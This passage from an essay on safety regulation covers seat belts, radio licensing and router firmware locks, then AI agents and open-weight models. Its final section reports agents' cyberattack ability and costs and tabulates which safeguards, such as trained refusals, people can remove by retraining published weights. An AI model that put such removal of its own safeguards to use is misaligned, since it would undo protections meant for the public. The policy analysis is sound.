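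The result depends on the effectiveness estimates and on accurate records of whether the people killed were wearing belts. Kahane calls it "a leap of faith" to infer survivors whom nobody can name. He also assumes that people would have driven just as far and in the same way without the devices. His estimate is good evidence that the devices help people in crashes, but it can't show whether drivers take more risks because of them.

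Nearly all the benefit goes to people inside vehicles. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists account for 2,936 of the lives saved, or less than half of one per cent. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) attributes 561,460 of the lives saved, or 92%, to devices that protect people during a crash rather than prevent one.

### How much the rules added

Kahane's total includes features that carmakers fitted before any safety standard required them. Every car that General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors built in North America for the 1967 model year had a collapsible steering column, though the standard took effect only in January 1968. Manufacturers had developed the column before the safety agency existed. But the government had already decided to require such features in the cars it bought, so the manufacturers' decision was not entirely voluntary.

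Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, tried to separate the effect of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) from what carmakers did voluntarily. They extended the count of lives saved to 2019, reached a total of more than 860,000, and attributed 552,174 (64%) to the standards. The regulator, NHTSA, credited the standards with all 860,000 when it announced the results in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*.

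To separate a rule's effect from voluntary adoption, Simons and colleagues used the share of new cars that had a device just before NHTSA proposed the rule. If 30% had it, they counted 30% as voluntary in every later year and attributed the other 70% to the rule. This gives the rule too much credit when a device is already spreading. Between 2004 and 2007, the share of new vehicles with electronic stability control rose from 12.5% to 20.2% for cars and from 16.8% to 49.4% for light trucks, years before every new vehicle had to have it. Some later buyers would surely have got it anyway. The method can also give the rule too little credit, because a manufacturer that expects a rule may add the device before the proposal.

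By 2019, the safety equipment in an average new car cost $2,428 and weighed 239 pounds. Over 52 years, such equipment cost about $1 trillion, including extra fuel, and saved $3.7 trillion in medical bills, lost work, damage and similar losses. The benefits rise to $17.3 trillion if they include the value people put on life and health. The costs don't include the campaigns that persuaded people to wear their seat belts.

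### What a belt does when people wear it

Ford and Chrysler offered lap belts as an option in some cars in 1956. Wisconsin required them in new cars in 1961, about half the states had similar laws by 1964, and American carmakers soon fitted them in the front of every new car. The federal standard of 1968 added belts for the other seats and shoulder belts in most cars. From the 1974 model year, cars had the modern three-point belt, which joins the lap and shoulder straps. This was an improvement because only 15 to 25% of people who fastened a lap belt had also fastened a separate shoulder belt.

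Careful drivers are more likely to wear belts, so a simple comparison of belted and unbelted drivers would exaggerate the benefit. Kahane describes how researchers avoided this by comparing two people in the same car. In fatal crashes where neither the driver nor the front passenger wore a belt, 16,503 drivers and 16,786 passengers died, a ratio of 0.98. Where only the driver wore one, 288 drivers and 589 passengers died, a ratio of 0.49. The ratio fell by half, so the belt had roughly halved the driver's risk of death. The benefit for passengers was smaller, and NHTSA uses a 45% reduction for drivers and front passengers together. In light trucks, which roll over more often, it uses 60%.

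From 1986 this method overstated the effectiveness of seat belts. States had begun to fine people for not wearing them, which gave survivors a reason to tell the police that they had. The estimate jumped to more than 60%, and NHTSA had to correct for the false reports.

The three-factor formula shows how much depended on use. By 1984 nearly every car had belts, but only 14% of drivers wore them:

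**0.45 × 1 × 0.14 = 0.06**

Belts were therefore preventing about 6% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in the front seats of cars. By the same calculation, they prevented 39% in 2012, when 86% of people in front seats wore them, although the belts were no more effective.

The 39% is probably too high. NHTSA's official figure of 12,174 lives saved implies that belts prevented about 36% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in cars and light trucks. The formula should give more than 39% for that group, because belts work better in trucks. It probably overestimates because the 86% belt-use rate comes from watching traffic in daylight, and people who have severe crashes are less likely to be wearing a belt.

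A less effective safety device can save more lives if it works automatically. In frontal crashes, a seat belt cuts the risk of death by about 50%, compared with 12% for a collapsible steering column. But when 14% of drivers wore belts, belts prevented only about 7% of drivers' deaths in these crashes. Belts began saving more lives than the column when use passed 24%, around 1986. Electronic stability control also works automatically. It saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when only about a fifth of vehicles had it, so it might save roughly five times as many once every vehicle does.

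### The interlock

NHTSA first tried to raise belt use with engineering. Cars built from September 1973 had an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front buckled up. In theory this would raise use to almost 100%, but many owners hated it. A dog or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and some people fastened the belt behind them or disconnected the system.

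In October 1974, little more than a year after the interlock appeared, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it or a warning buzzer longer than eight seconds. The short buzzer that replaced it did not increase belt use, which fell from 19% of drivers in 1976 to 11% in 1979. Like the speed governor in Cincinnati, the interlock was technically simple but needed the people it restrained to accept it.

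### Insurers and the airbag case

NHTSA then turned to protection that depended less on the user. In 1977 it ordered carmakers to phase in either airbags or automatic belts, which move into place when the door closes or the engine starts. In 1981, under a new president, it withdrew the order, arguing that owners would detach the automatic belts that manufacturers planned to put in nearly all their cars.

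State Farm and other insurers, which pay for injuries, challenged the withdrawal and won in the Supreme Court in 1983. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags alone. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Unlike an ordinary belt, an automatic belt protects people who do nothing, and it keeps protecting them unless they take the trouble to detach it.

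Later evidence partly supported both sides. Kahane reports that in 1987 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked 253 parked cars with automatic three-point belts and found that people had unbuckled more than 99% of the belts, which turned them into ordinary belts. But of 753 automatic belts that crossed only the chest, more than 95% were still connected. Many cars with chest belts also had a separate manual lap belt, which only 29% of people fastened in one survey. Manufacturers sold 31 million cars with automatic belts before they settled on airbags with ordinary belts.

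Insurers also put pressure on carmakers by publishing crash-test results. The government had begun rating new cars in the late 1970s, and in 1995 the insurers' institute, IIHS, started its own tests to encourage designs that went beyond the federal standards. Fixed standards give a manufacturer no reason to do better than the minimum. Ratings have no legal force, but they provide that reason because a poor one can reduce sales.

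### Belt laws

The insurers' victory also helped bring about the state belt laws. NHTSA issued a new order for automatic protection in July 1984, but promised to cancel it if states with two thirds of the population passed suitable belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers that wanted to avoid the cost of airbags therefore campaigned for the laws. Many of the new laws did not meet the federal conditions, so the order stayed in force.

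The first state law requiring seat belt use took effect in New York on 1 December 1984. By 1987, 29 states had such laws, and belt use had risen from 14% to 42%. A national publicity campaign in the early 1980s had raised belt use by only about three percentage points. By 1995 every state except New Hampshire had a seat belt law, and ABC 17 News reports that New Hampshire still has none for adults.

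Belt use kept rising after most states had laws, from 49% in 1990 to 86% in 2012. Stricter enforcement is one likely reason. Under many of the early laws, the police could fine an unbelted driver only if they had stopped the car for something else. The number of states that let them stop a car for a belt offence alone grew from nine in 1993 to 33 in 2012. Campaigns such as "Click It or Ticket" combined police checks with advertising, so that people expected a fine. Kahane also points to habit, because many adults had by then worn belts since childhood. It is hard to separate these causes, or to tell how far use would fall if the police stopped enforcing the laws.

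### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the federal standards had not reduced road deaths. His reasoning resembles moral hazard in insurance. Drivers who are less likely to get hurt in a crash have less reason to avoid one, so they may drive faster, and some of the danger then falls on pedestrians. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to predict what death rates would have been without regulation. Engineering studies implied that the new devices should have cut deaths by about 20%, but the actual overall death rate was no lower than he had predicted. Fewer people died inside cars than predicted, but there were more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

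This kind of prediction is sensitive to the choice of variables and the form of the equation. The economists Robert Crandall and John Graham reanalyzed the national data in 1984 and found some signs of riskier driving, but a much larger reduction in deaths among car occupants.

State belt laws took effect at different times, which allowed a better test. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used these differences in a 2003 study and found that wearing belts reduced total road deaths, though by less than NHTSA had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belt use increased deaths among people outside cars, as would be expected if belted drivers drove more carelessly.

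NHTSA had made a similar comparison in 1984, using 11 countries and Canadian provinces with belt laws. The fall in deaths there implied that belts were 47% effective at preventing deaths, close to the figure from comparing two people in the same car. If the laws had led to riskier driving, the extra crashes would have lowered the estimate from countries and provinces, but not the same-car estimate, which starts from crashes that have already happened.

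Kahane's figures also count against complete compensation. He splits the risk of death per mile for people in cars and light trucks into two indexes, one for the vehicle, including belt use, and one for everything else, and sets both at 100 for 1960. Between 1983 and 2012 the vehicle index fell from 87 to 44. For drivers to cancel that gain, the other index would have had to double, but it fell from 51 to 43. Better roads and medical care may have offset some riskier driving, but if drivers had compensated completely, those improvements would have had to cut the risk by 57% over the 29 years to produce that fall.

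Drivers may still partly compensate for safeguards by taking more risks, especially when they can feel the safeguard working. In an experiment with Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers who had antilock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as those without. Drivers cannot feel a collapsible steering column as they drive, so it is less likely to change how they drive.

### Roads, medicine and drink

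The risk of death per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane calculates that safer vehicles and seat belt use cut it by 56% and everything else cut it by 57%, which together leave 0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19 of the original risk. Most of the improvement from other causes came earlier, between 1965 and 1975, when many interstate highways opened, the baby boomers began to grow out of their most dangerous years, more women drove to work, and the country adopted a 55 mph speed limit. The vehicle index was still above 90 in 1975, because many older cars were on the road and few people wore belts. In the first years after it passed, the 1966 Act therefore contributed little to the fall in the death rate.

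Faster ambulances and better trauma care also saved lives, but Kahane does not estimate how many. The national death rate for all road users was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, a fifth of the 1966 rate.

Drink-driving became less acceptable in the 1980s. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which a bereaved mother founded in 1980, campaigned for tougher penalties, and states raised the drinking age to 21 and later lowered the legal alcohol limit. Alcohol-impaired driving accounted for more than 40% of road deaths in 1984 and 31% in 2012. The new laws and changing attitudes came at the same time and probably reinforced each other, so their effects are hard to separate. In 2019, crashes involving any alcohol still killed 14,219 people, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*. That was nearly four in ten of the year's road deaths.

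## Radio: amateurs with an examination, citizens band without one

A bad driver mainly endangers people on the same road, but a radio transmitter can disrupt reception hundreds of miles away. When two signals on nearby wavelengths reach a receiver together, the stronger one can make the other unreadable. The United States has let ordinary people use transmitters under two sets of rules. Radio amateurs have needed a licence since 1912, usually after an examination, and may use powerful sets they built themselves. Users of citizens band, which became a craze in the 1970s, never took an examination, but the rules allowed them only approved sets with a few watts of power.

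### The unlicensed years

Until December 1912 any American could build a transmitter and go on the air. Most amateurs used a spark set, in which current jumps across a gap and produces bursts of radio waves. In 1904 two Boston eighth-graders described a home-built set that covered eight miles, according to White's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)*. The next year Hugo Gernsback's New York company began to advertise complete outfits nationally, and by 1910 Chicago alone had an estimated 800 amateur stations.

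The Navy complained about amateurs near its station at Newport, Rhode Island, as early as 1906. In 1907 officials in Washington found they had no law to use against an amateur who was deliberately jamming the Navy Yard. When the Boston naval station asked amateurs to stop interfering, one replied, "Who ever heard of the navy, anyway?" In March 1909 a false distress call sent government ships on an all-night search off Newport. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wireless Amateurs Send Fake Messages of Wreck* (1909) blamed amateurs on the word of a naval officer, but did not explain how he knew.

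Government and commercial operators also caused interference. When a House subcommittee considered regulation in 1910, Congressman Roberts of Massachusetts listed cases of them interfering with each other, and of amateurs interfering with both. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), supporters of regulation also submitted hundreds of pages of radio logs. These were collections of incidents, so they can't show what share of the interference came from amateurs. The Navy's equipment was also primitive, which made it easier to disturb. Some amateurs passed on naval messages when the Navy's stations were out of order.

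### The *Titanic*

The most serious charge against the amateurs is that they hampered the rescue of the *Titanic*'s passengers in April 1912. Middle Tennessee State University states in its online First Amendment encyclopedia, without citing evidence, that amateurs on the East Coast filled the air with noise and delayed the relay of the ship's distress signal. National Geographic's *Why Titanic’s first call for help wasn’t an SOS signal* also blames amateurs for interfering with the ship's messages.

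Several ships heard the *Titanic* directly, so the rescue didn't depend on a relay through the United States. One of them, the *Carpathia*, was 58 miles away and picked up 712 survivors. The *Californian* was probably within 20 miles, but its only operator had gone off duty after the *Titanic*'s operator told him to shut up. Hoolihan's *The Titanic and Radio Frequency Interference* attributes part of the failure to the *Titanic*'s own powerful signals, which led some nearby ships to turn off their receivers.

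Distance also counts against the charge. The wreck was more than a thousand miles from New York, and Continelli's *A History of Amateur Radio* gives amateur stations of the time a range of 250 to 500 miles. Radio waves can travel farther at night, so some faint interference is possible, but amateurs are very unlikely to have caused any deaths.

Amateurs may have disrupted the news afterwards. Howeth writes that for a day the *Carpathia* and the shore stations struggled against "chattering operators", but doesn't say whether these were amateurs. The radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi gave a milder account in the U.S. Senate's *Testimony of Guglielmo Marconi*. He thought there had been slight interference near New York and practically none farther out, though he had heard that many unknown stations called the ship for news. Marconi had not been there and had spoken to the operators for only a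 few minutes. He later told the inquiry that his American company had shut down any of its stations that might interfere, so professional stations could evidently cause interference too.

Taussig (1922), in *The Book of Radio*, recalls that New York's amateurs kept silent on the night after the sinking so that a naval ship could send the survivors' names to shore. He says static was the main obstacle. Two stations broke the silence, and Dr Hudson, a prominent amateur, used his loud transmitter to warn them off. Taussig was defending fellow amateurs ten years later and describes a single night, but his story suggests that they could sometimes restrain one another without a law.

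The U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Inquiry Report* nevertheless called for a law against interference by amateurs, and recommended a radio bill that the Senate had already passed. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *August 1912* describes the resulting Act as prompted by the Titanic disaster. Howeth disagrees, because a Senate subcommittee had finished its work on the bill before the ship sank. The United States needed such a law anyway because it had ratified an international radio treaty on 3 April. The sinking probably made the bill easier to pass.

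### Licences and the 200-metre limit

The U.S. Congress's *An Act to regulate radio communication* (1912) took effect on 13 December. A station and its operator both needed a licence unless the station's signals stayed within one state and did not interfere with signals from outside it. Applicants for a first-grade amateur licence took a written examination and showed they could send and receive Morse code, usually at five words a minute. People who lived too far from an examiner could get a second-grade licence simply by applying.

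Amateurs could use wavelengths of up to 200 metres and up to one kilowatt of power, but only half a kilowatt within five nautical miles of a naval or military station. Penalties varied by offence.

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Operating a station without a licence | $500 and loss of the equipment |
| Breaking a technical rule, such as the wavelength limit | $100 for the owner and $25 for the operator |
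| Deliberate interference | $500, a year in prison, or both |
| False distress call | $2,500, five years in prison, or both |

The wavelength limit separated amateurs from ships. Ships used wavelengths of 300 and 600 metres, or about 1,000 and 500 kilohertz, while amateurs now had to stay at 1,500 kilohertz or above. The bill would originally have let amateurs go down to 1,000 kilohertz, right beside one of the ships' channels, but the final version left a gap of 500 kilohertz.

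The gap worked only if the amateur's signal was narrow enough. Each spark produces a burst of waves that fades away, and the faster it fades, the more widely its energy spreads across other frequencies. The Act limited this fading by capping a quantity called the logarithmic decrement at 0.2, which means that each wave in the burst had to be at least e^(−0.2), or 82%, as strong as the one before. For a burst of this kind, the width of the band where the signal has at least half its peak power is approximately

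**frequency × decrement ÷ π = 1,500 × 0.2 ÷ 3.14 ≈ 95 kilohertz**

The power of such a signal at the ships' 1,000-kilohertz channel would be roughly 1% of its peak, or about 19% with a cruder transmitter that had a decrement of 1. Even 1% could drown out a distant ship if the receiver was close to the amateur, which is a good reason for the lower power limit near naval stations. Marconi had told the senators that stations on different wavelengths could not interfere with each other, but this was too optimistic for spark sets.

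Gernsback, who made his living from amateurs, had proposed the 200-metre and one-kilowatt limits in his magazine that February. He predicted that complaints would then "cease automatically" (Gernsback, 1912). An amateur who transmitted all night on a clean 200-metre signal would indeed hardly disturb a ship. But nothing in a home-built set kept it at 200 metres, so the owner had to tune it correctly and the government had to check.

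The government was hardly ready to do so. Chamberlain (1912), in *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation*, reported that inspectors had reached their posts only in November and that their special measuring instruments would not arrive until January. He had $37,880 for the year to enforce all the radio laws, including those for ships. The Act made some allowance for amateurs' lack of equipment by requiring a written warning and a chance to adjust the transmitter before they could be fined for a broad or impure signal.

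### Did licensing drive amateurs off the air?

Continelli writes that there were an estimated 10,000 stations before the Act but only 1,200 licences by the end of 1912, and that amateur radio was slowly dying. The comparison is misleading because the Act had been in force for less than three weeks by then, and Chamberlain had said the government could not apply it in the interior states before 1913. The date may also be wrong, because another count gives almost the same number of new licences, 1,185, for the first four months of 1913.

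The two figures also measure different things. Small stations in the middle of a large state often needed no licence, and many amateurs who did need one never applied. By mid-1914 there were, on one count, more than 5,000 licensed amateurs and perhaps twice as many transmitters in use. The original 10,000 was an estimate, and estimates varied widely. Gernsback claimed 400,000 wireless amateurs in 1912, which must have included many people who only listened.

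There is therefore no good evidence that the number of transmitters fell. White finds that amateur radio grew steadily after licensing began, and Hooper (1952), in *History of Naval Radio*, recalls about 17,000 licensed amateurs in 1922. But amateurs did lose range. Continelli estimates that a spark station could reach only 25 to 50 miles on 200 metres. From 1913, a better receiver invented by the young amateur Edwin Armstrong extended this to as much as 350 miles. It fed part of the amplified signal back to be amplified again.

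### Clubs and inspectors

Amateur clubs made their own rules before the Act. A 1910 rule from Chicago was "Don't interfere with commercial stations, or one day you will miss your antennae." An Atlanta club elected an inspector, who examined members' stations and suggested improvements. The club's president admitted in a letter that many members used wavelengths above 200 metres, but said they took care not to disturb anyone. The Commerce Department published the letter in 1916 and praised the club's spirit of cooperation.

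The Atlanta amateurs had broken the rule but apparently kept to its purpose. They were far from the coast, and the Act allowed the government to waive its technical rules where no interference could result. The club's own account is the only evidence for this, but it is reasonable to believe.

Officials were less tolerant near the sea. The Bureau of Navigation's *Radio Service Bulletin* for January 1916 names eight Los Angeles amateurs whom inspectors had caught transmitting on wavelengths above 200 metres. Four had their licences suspended, three paid fines and one was not penalised. A San Francisco amateur also temporarily lost his licence after using false call signals and interfering with messages between a coastal station and a steamship.

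Courts made the law easier to enforce. In 1914 a Los Angeles amateur argued that he needed no licence because he could not interfere with nearby commercial stations or reach another state. The judge fined him because he could still have spoiled other amateurs' reception of signals from outside California. In a later Connecticut case, a judge ruled that the government had to prove only that unlicensed equipment in use could interfere, not that it had done so. Inspectors no longer had to wait for interference before acting. The Connecticut defendant was fined only $5 plus costs.

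### The League and its volunteers

The engineer Hiram Percy Maxim proposed the American Radio Relay League in 1914, after he needed another amateur's help to get a message from Hartford to Springfield, 30 miles away. The League organised chains of stations to pass messages across the country, which gave members a practical reason to follow common procedures.

The Bureau of Navigation was also willing to license a limited number of inland League members to use the 425-metre wavelength, and it told its inspectors to consider the League's endorsement when they assessed applications. Amateurs who caused interference could lose this privilege. The League therefore had a reason to endorse only competent operators, and members had a reason to keep its good opinion.

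In 1928 Paul Segal, an amateur and lawyer, wrote the Amateur's Code, which asks operators to be considerate and never knowingly lessen other people's pleasure on the air. Nobody has shown that it changed their behaviour. The League's volunteer observers listened for faulty signals and rule-breaking and sent the operator a friendly notice, often before the government knew. Many faults were accidental, and an operator can't easily hear how their own signal sounds at a distance.

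In 1982 Congress allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has regulated American radio since 1934, to use volunteers to monitor the amateur bands and help run examinations. The League's current Volunteer Monitors began work in 2020 under an agreement with the FCC. They collect evidence and send notices, including some that praise good operating, but only the FCC can impose a penalty. Many of the volunteers' cases therefore end with advice, and the FCC can concentrate on people who ignore it.

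The programme reports hours of listening and numbers of notices, which don't measure how many amateurs follow the rules. More notices could mean more violations or more listening. To estimate a compliance rate, monitors would have to sample transmissions at random and record those that follow the rules as well as those that break them. Without that, the amateurs' reputation for policing themselves rests mostly on a small enforcement staff having been able to manage a very large number of powerful stations.

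### Cleaner transmitters

Better transmitters removed much of the interference that had led to the 1912 Act. In the 1920s amateurs replaced spark sets with vacuum-tube transmitters, which produce a continuous wave at one frequency. A Morse signal sent this way needs only a few hundred hertz of bandwidth, while a legal spark signal at 200 metres took up about 95,000, so hundreds of the new stations could fit in the space of one spark station. Quartz crystals then helped keep transmitters on their frequency.

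Amateurs had their own reason to switch from spark to continuous waves, which carried farther for the same power. In November 1923, amateurs in Connecticut and France held the first two-way amateur conversation across the Atlantic. Hooper, a naval officer, thought the amateurs' results too freakish to rely on, but remarkable enough that he began a serious study of short waves. Regulators kept spark off the new short-wave bands in 1924 and banned it for amateurs altogether a few years later, after most had already given it up.

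This makes it hard to credit the licence alone for the decline in interference. Within about 15 years, operators gained experience, the League organised them and their equipment improved. The licence may also have sped up the change, because amateurs who had to stay on short wavelengths had good reason to find out what those wavelengths could do.

### Shutting everyone down

Under the 1912 Act, every licence allowed the president to close the station in wartime. In April 1917 the government ordered amateurs to take down their aerials and dismantle their transmitters and receivers. Amateurs could not transmit again until late 1919. The government closed them down again after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and began to let them back on the air in November 1945.

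Licensing made these orders much easier to carry out, since the government knew where the licensed stations were. A transmitter can also be located while it is in use. Two receivers with directional aerials each find the direction of the signal, and the station lies where the lines cross. The FCC used this method during the Second World War to track down illegal stations. A receiver sends out little or nothing, so the 1917 order to dismantle receivers must have depended far more on people obeying it.

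### The end of the Morse test

The Morse test lasted for more than 90 years. By the end it had little to do with preventing interference, since most amateurs could talk by voice. But it still took weeks of practice, and supporters argued that this kept out people who weren't serious and that without it the amateur bands would become like citizens band.

The FCC removed the Morse test in stages. In 1991 it created a licence without Morse for frequencies above 30 megahertz, which mostly carry over short distances. In 2000 it cut the required speed for all other licences to five words a minute, and on 23 February 2007 it dropped the test. Applicants still had to pass written examinations on the rules, radio theory and safety.

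The number of American amateur licences rose by 11%, from about 655,000 in 2007 to about 726,000 at the end of 2014, while the population grew by about 6%. The number had been falling since 2003, so ending the test may have helped to reverse the decline. But a licence lasts ten years, and many people who took the new licence in the early 1990s and then lost interest would have dropped off the list shortly before 2007. That would have produced a dip and a partial recovery even if the test had not changed.

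Behaviour did not obviously collapse, and the FCC did not bring the test back. This suggests that amateurs don't need to pass a difficult test unrelated to interference in order to behave well. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the written examination, which remained. Experienced amateurs also still outnumbered the newcomers and could set an example for them.

### Citizens band

The FCC opened the 27-megahertz citizens band in 1958 for short-range personal and business messages. Users had to apply for a licence, give their call sign on the air and keep their power to about four watts, but they took no examination. The licence was a form of registration, like Britain's first driving licences.

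The citizens band boom followed the oil crisis of 1973. Truck drivers used the radios to find fuel and to warn each other of police enforcing the new 55 mph speed limit, and songs and films made the radios fashionable. The FCC cut the licence fee from $20 to $4 in 1975 and increased the number of channels from 23 to 40 in 1977. By the late 1970s it had issued more than ten million citizens band licences, compared with roughly 300,000 for amateurs, and many other people used the radios without a licence.

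Many users ignored the rules. They called themselves by nicknames ("handles") instead of their call signs, talked for longer than allowed and tried to reach stations beyond the legal limit of 150 miles. Some bought amplifiers that raised their power from the legal four watts to several hundred. Anyone near such a station may hear nothing else on the same channel.

The FCC had far too few field staff to pursue millions of people, many of whom were in moving vehicles and gave no traceable name. In 1983 it stopped issuing individual licences for citizens band. Anyone may now use an approved radio within the rules, without applying or giving a call sign. The FCC lost little by this, because many users had never joined the register and didn't use its call signs, so it had been of little help in finding offenders.

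### What the equipment rules achieved

The FCC kept the rules on equipment. The FCC or a body it recognises must approve each model's design before anyone may sell it, a step called equipment authorisation. The radio must keep to the permitted channels and to four watts for ordinary voice, and its owner may not modify it to exceed these limits. For people who use the radio as sold, these rules are passive safeguards.

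Equipment rules could also deal with harm that users didn't know they were causing. A transmitter produces weak signals, called harmonics, at multiples of its main frequency. Citizens band radios used frequencies around 27 megahertz, and twice that is 54, the bottom of American television channel 2, so a radio could spoil a neighbour's picture even if its owner obeyed every rule. The FCC set stricter limits on harmonics for the new 40-channel radios. Better filters would have reduced the interference from every new radio immediately, though some older televisions also picked up signals they should have rejected.

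The power limit was easier to defeat because the owner could add an amplifier. In 1978 the FCC banned the manufacture and sale of amplifiers that worked between 24 and 35 megahertz. That range included an amateur band at 28 megahertz, so the ban also restricted people who had passed an examination and could legally use high power. In 2006 the FCC narrowed the ban to amplifiers that could work on or very near citizens band.

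Some sellers got around these rules by selling powerful "ten-metre amateur" radios that a buyer could convert to citizens band by cutting a wire or moving a plug. In 2004 the FCC proposed a fine of $125,000 for Pilot Travel Centers, a chain of truck stops, over radios of this kind. Controls on sales are useful because a chain of shops is easier to find than a driver who uses a nickname on the air, but they can't reach radios that people already own or import themselves.

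Most owners probably never bought an amplifier, because one cost money and a basic set was enough to talk to nearby cars. Most sets therefore probably stayed within the legal limit, though not the ones that caused the most trouble. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of illegal sets over time. Congestion eased when the craze ended around 1980, for reasons that had little to do with the rules.

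### Why amateurs behaved better

Amateurs today may use up to 1,500 watts, about 375 times the citizens band limit for ordinary voice. They may also build and alter their own transmitters without having each design approved. The FCC can allow this because it relies on operators' knowledge and can identify them. It knows almost nothing about citizens band users, so it restricts their equipment.

The contrast is still poor evidence that the examination itself improved behaviour. There were more than 30 times as many citizens band licences as amateur licences in the late 1970s, so even equally well-behaved users would have produced far more complaints and crowding. People also wanted different things from their radios, and drivers who were helping each other avoid speeding tickets had a reason not to give a call sign that could be traced to their home address.

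Amateurs often want to be identified. Many collect contacts with distant stations and exchange postcards to prove them, which they can't do under a false name. They talk to the same people for years and may have spent a lot of money and time on their stations, so a suspended licence is a real loss. A citizens band user could change nicknames from one day to the next.

Comparing the amateurs before and after licensing is somewhat more informative. Before 1912 they had no examination or official call signs, and Taussig describes New York evenings full of bantering, squabbling and jamming, much like citizens band in the 1970s. Their behaviour seems to have improved once they had licences, and White thinks the new regulations forced them to become more disciplined and proficient. But the hobby was also maturing and the equipment was getting better, so this comparison can't isolate the effect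 of the licence either.

The examination probably helped by teaching people how to avoid accidental interference and by making a licence hard enough to get that holders wanted to keep it. The second effect depended on call signs, listeners who would report offenders and a regulator that could suspend the licence. An examination for ten million anonymous citizens band users would have achieved much less, unless it had deterred most of them from going on the air.

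### Routers and replaceable software

The owner of a citizens band radio had to open the case or buy an amplifier to exceed its limits. In a modern Wi-Fi router, software sets the channel and the power. Owners who can replace the software may be able to change those limits, and one person can publish the method for everyone else, as happens with open-weight AI models.

Some routers share frequencies near 5 gigahertz with the weather radars that warn airports of dangerous winds. A router on these channels must switch to another channel if it detects radar. Starting in 2009, the FCC traced interference at San Juan and other airports to outdoor wireless equipment. Much of this equipment belonged to internet providers that had set it up wrongly or switched off radar detection, so the known offenders were mainly businesses rather than people experimenting at home.

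The FCC tightened its rules in 2014. In guidance issued in March 2015, it asked manufacturers to explain how they stopped owners from installing other people's software, and named DD-WRT, a popular replacement for the programs that came with routers. Owners had good reasons to use such software. It could fix security flaws after a manufacturer had stopped issuing updates, and researchers used it to improve how networks handled traffic.

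That October more than 200 engineers and other experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, objected that a general lock would leave insecure routers in people's homes. They proposed that manufacturers publish the software and fix security flaws promptly. In November the FCC revised its guidance to say that it wanted to prevent only changes that took the radio outside its approved limits. But locking the whole router was often cheaper than separating the radio controls from everything else, and in early 2016 TP-Link, a large Chinese manufacturer, began to lock the routers it sold in America.

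In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 in a settlement with the FCC. Some of its routers had let American owners choose another country's settings and so exceed the American power limit on certain channels. TP-Link's own software offered this option, so a lock against outside software would not have prevented it. The company also agreed to work with independent programmers and chip makers on routers that would accept outside software while keeping the radio within its limits.

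Linksys, a competitor, had already done something similar on some models by storing the radio limits in a separate part of the memory. Owners could then replace most of the software without changing the limits that protected other people. A skilled owner might still get round this. Neither the FCC nor the manufacturers published figures on how many people had used replacement software to exceed the limits.

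## AI agents: safeguards built into the model and its software

Someone who runs an AI agent on their own computer can change almost everything about it, much as someone who replaces a router's software can change how its radio behaves. An agent consists of a model and ordinary software. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training. The software gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or someone stops it.

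NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that by February 2026 agents could work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released that month, succeeded roughly half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Developers have since released stronger models.

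### Who can run an agent

Most people can open an account with a provider and use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and the download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion of them. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes.

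Few people own a computer that large, but they can rent one, pay a company that runs open models for customers, or wait for smaller models to improve. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models from no more than a year earlier.

Open models are not far behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model on a general index of ability was Kimi K3.1 Pro. A publicly available closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

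The lag in hacking ability is longer. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In October, Barry estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two used different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap had widened again.

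Cost is hardly a barrier to using AI agents for cyberattacks. In one of AISI's tests, an agent tries to get through a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model got less far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

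Open agents will therefore probably be able to do whatever hosted agents can do today within about half a year, without the hosted model's provider monitoring them. The remaining protection will then depend on where the safeguards are.

| Safeguard | Passive for the user? | Who can remove it? | Does it survive publication of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Anyone who can obtain the missing material and train the model on it | Yes, but further training can undo it |
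| Trained refusals | Yes | Anyone who can retrain or edit the model | Only until somebody removes them |
| Monitoring and account checks | Yes, though the provider has to keep working at them | The provider | No |
| Permissions and isolation | Mostly, once somebody has set them up | Whoever runs the agent | No, each operator has to add them |

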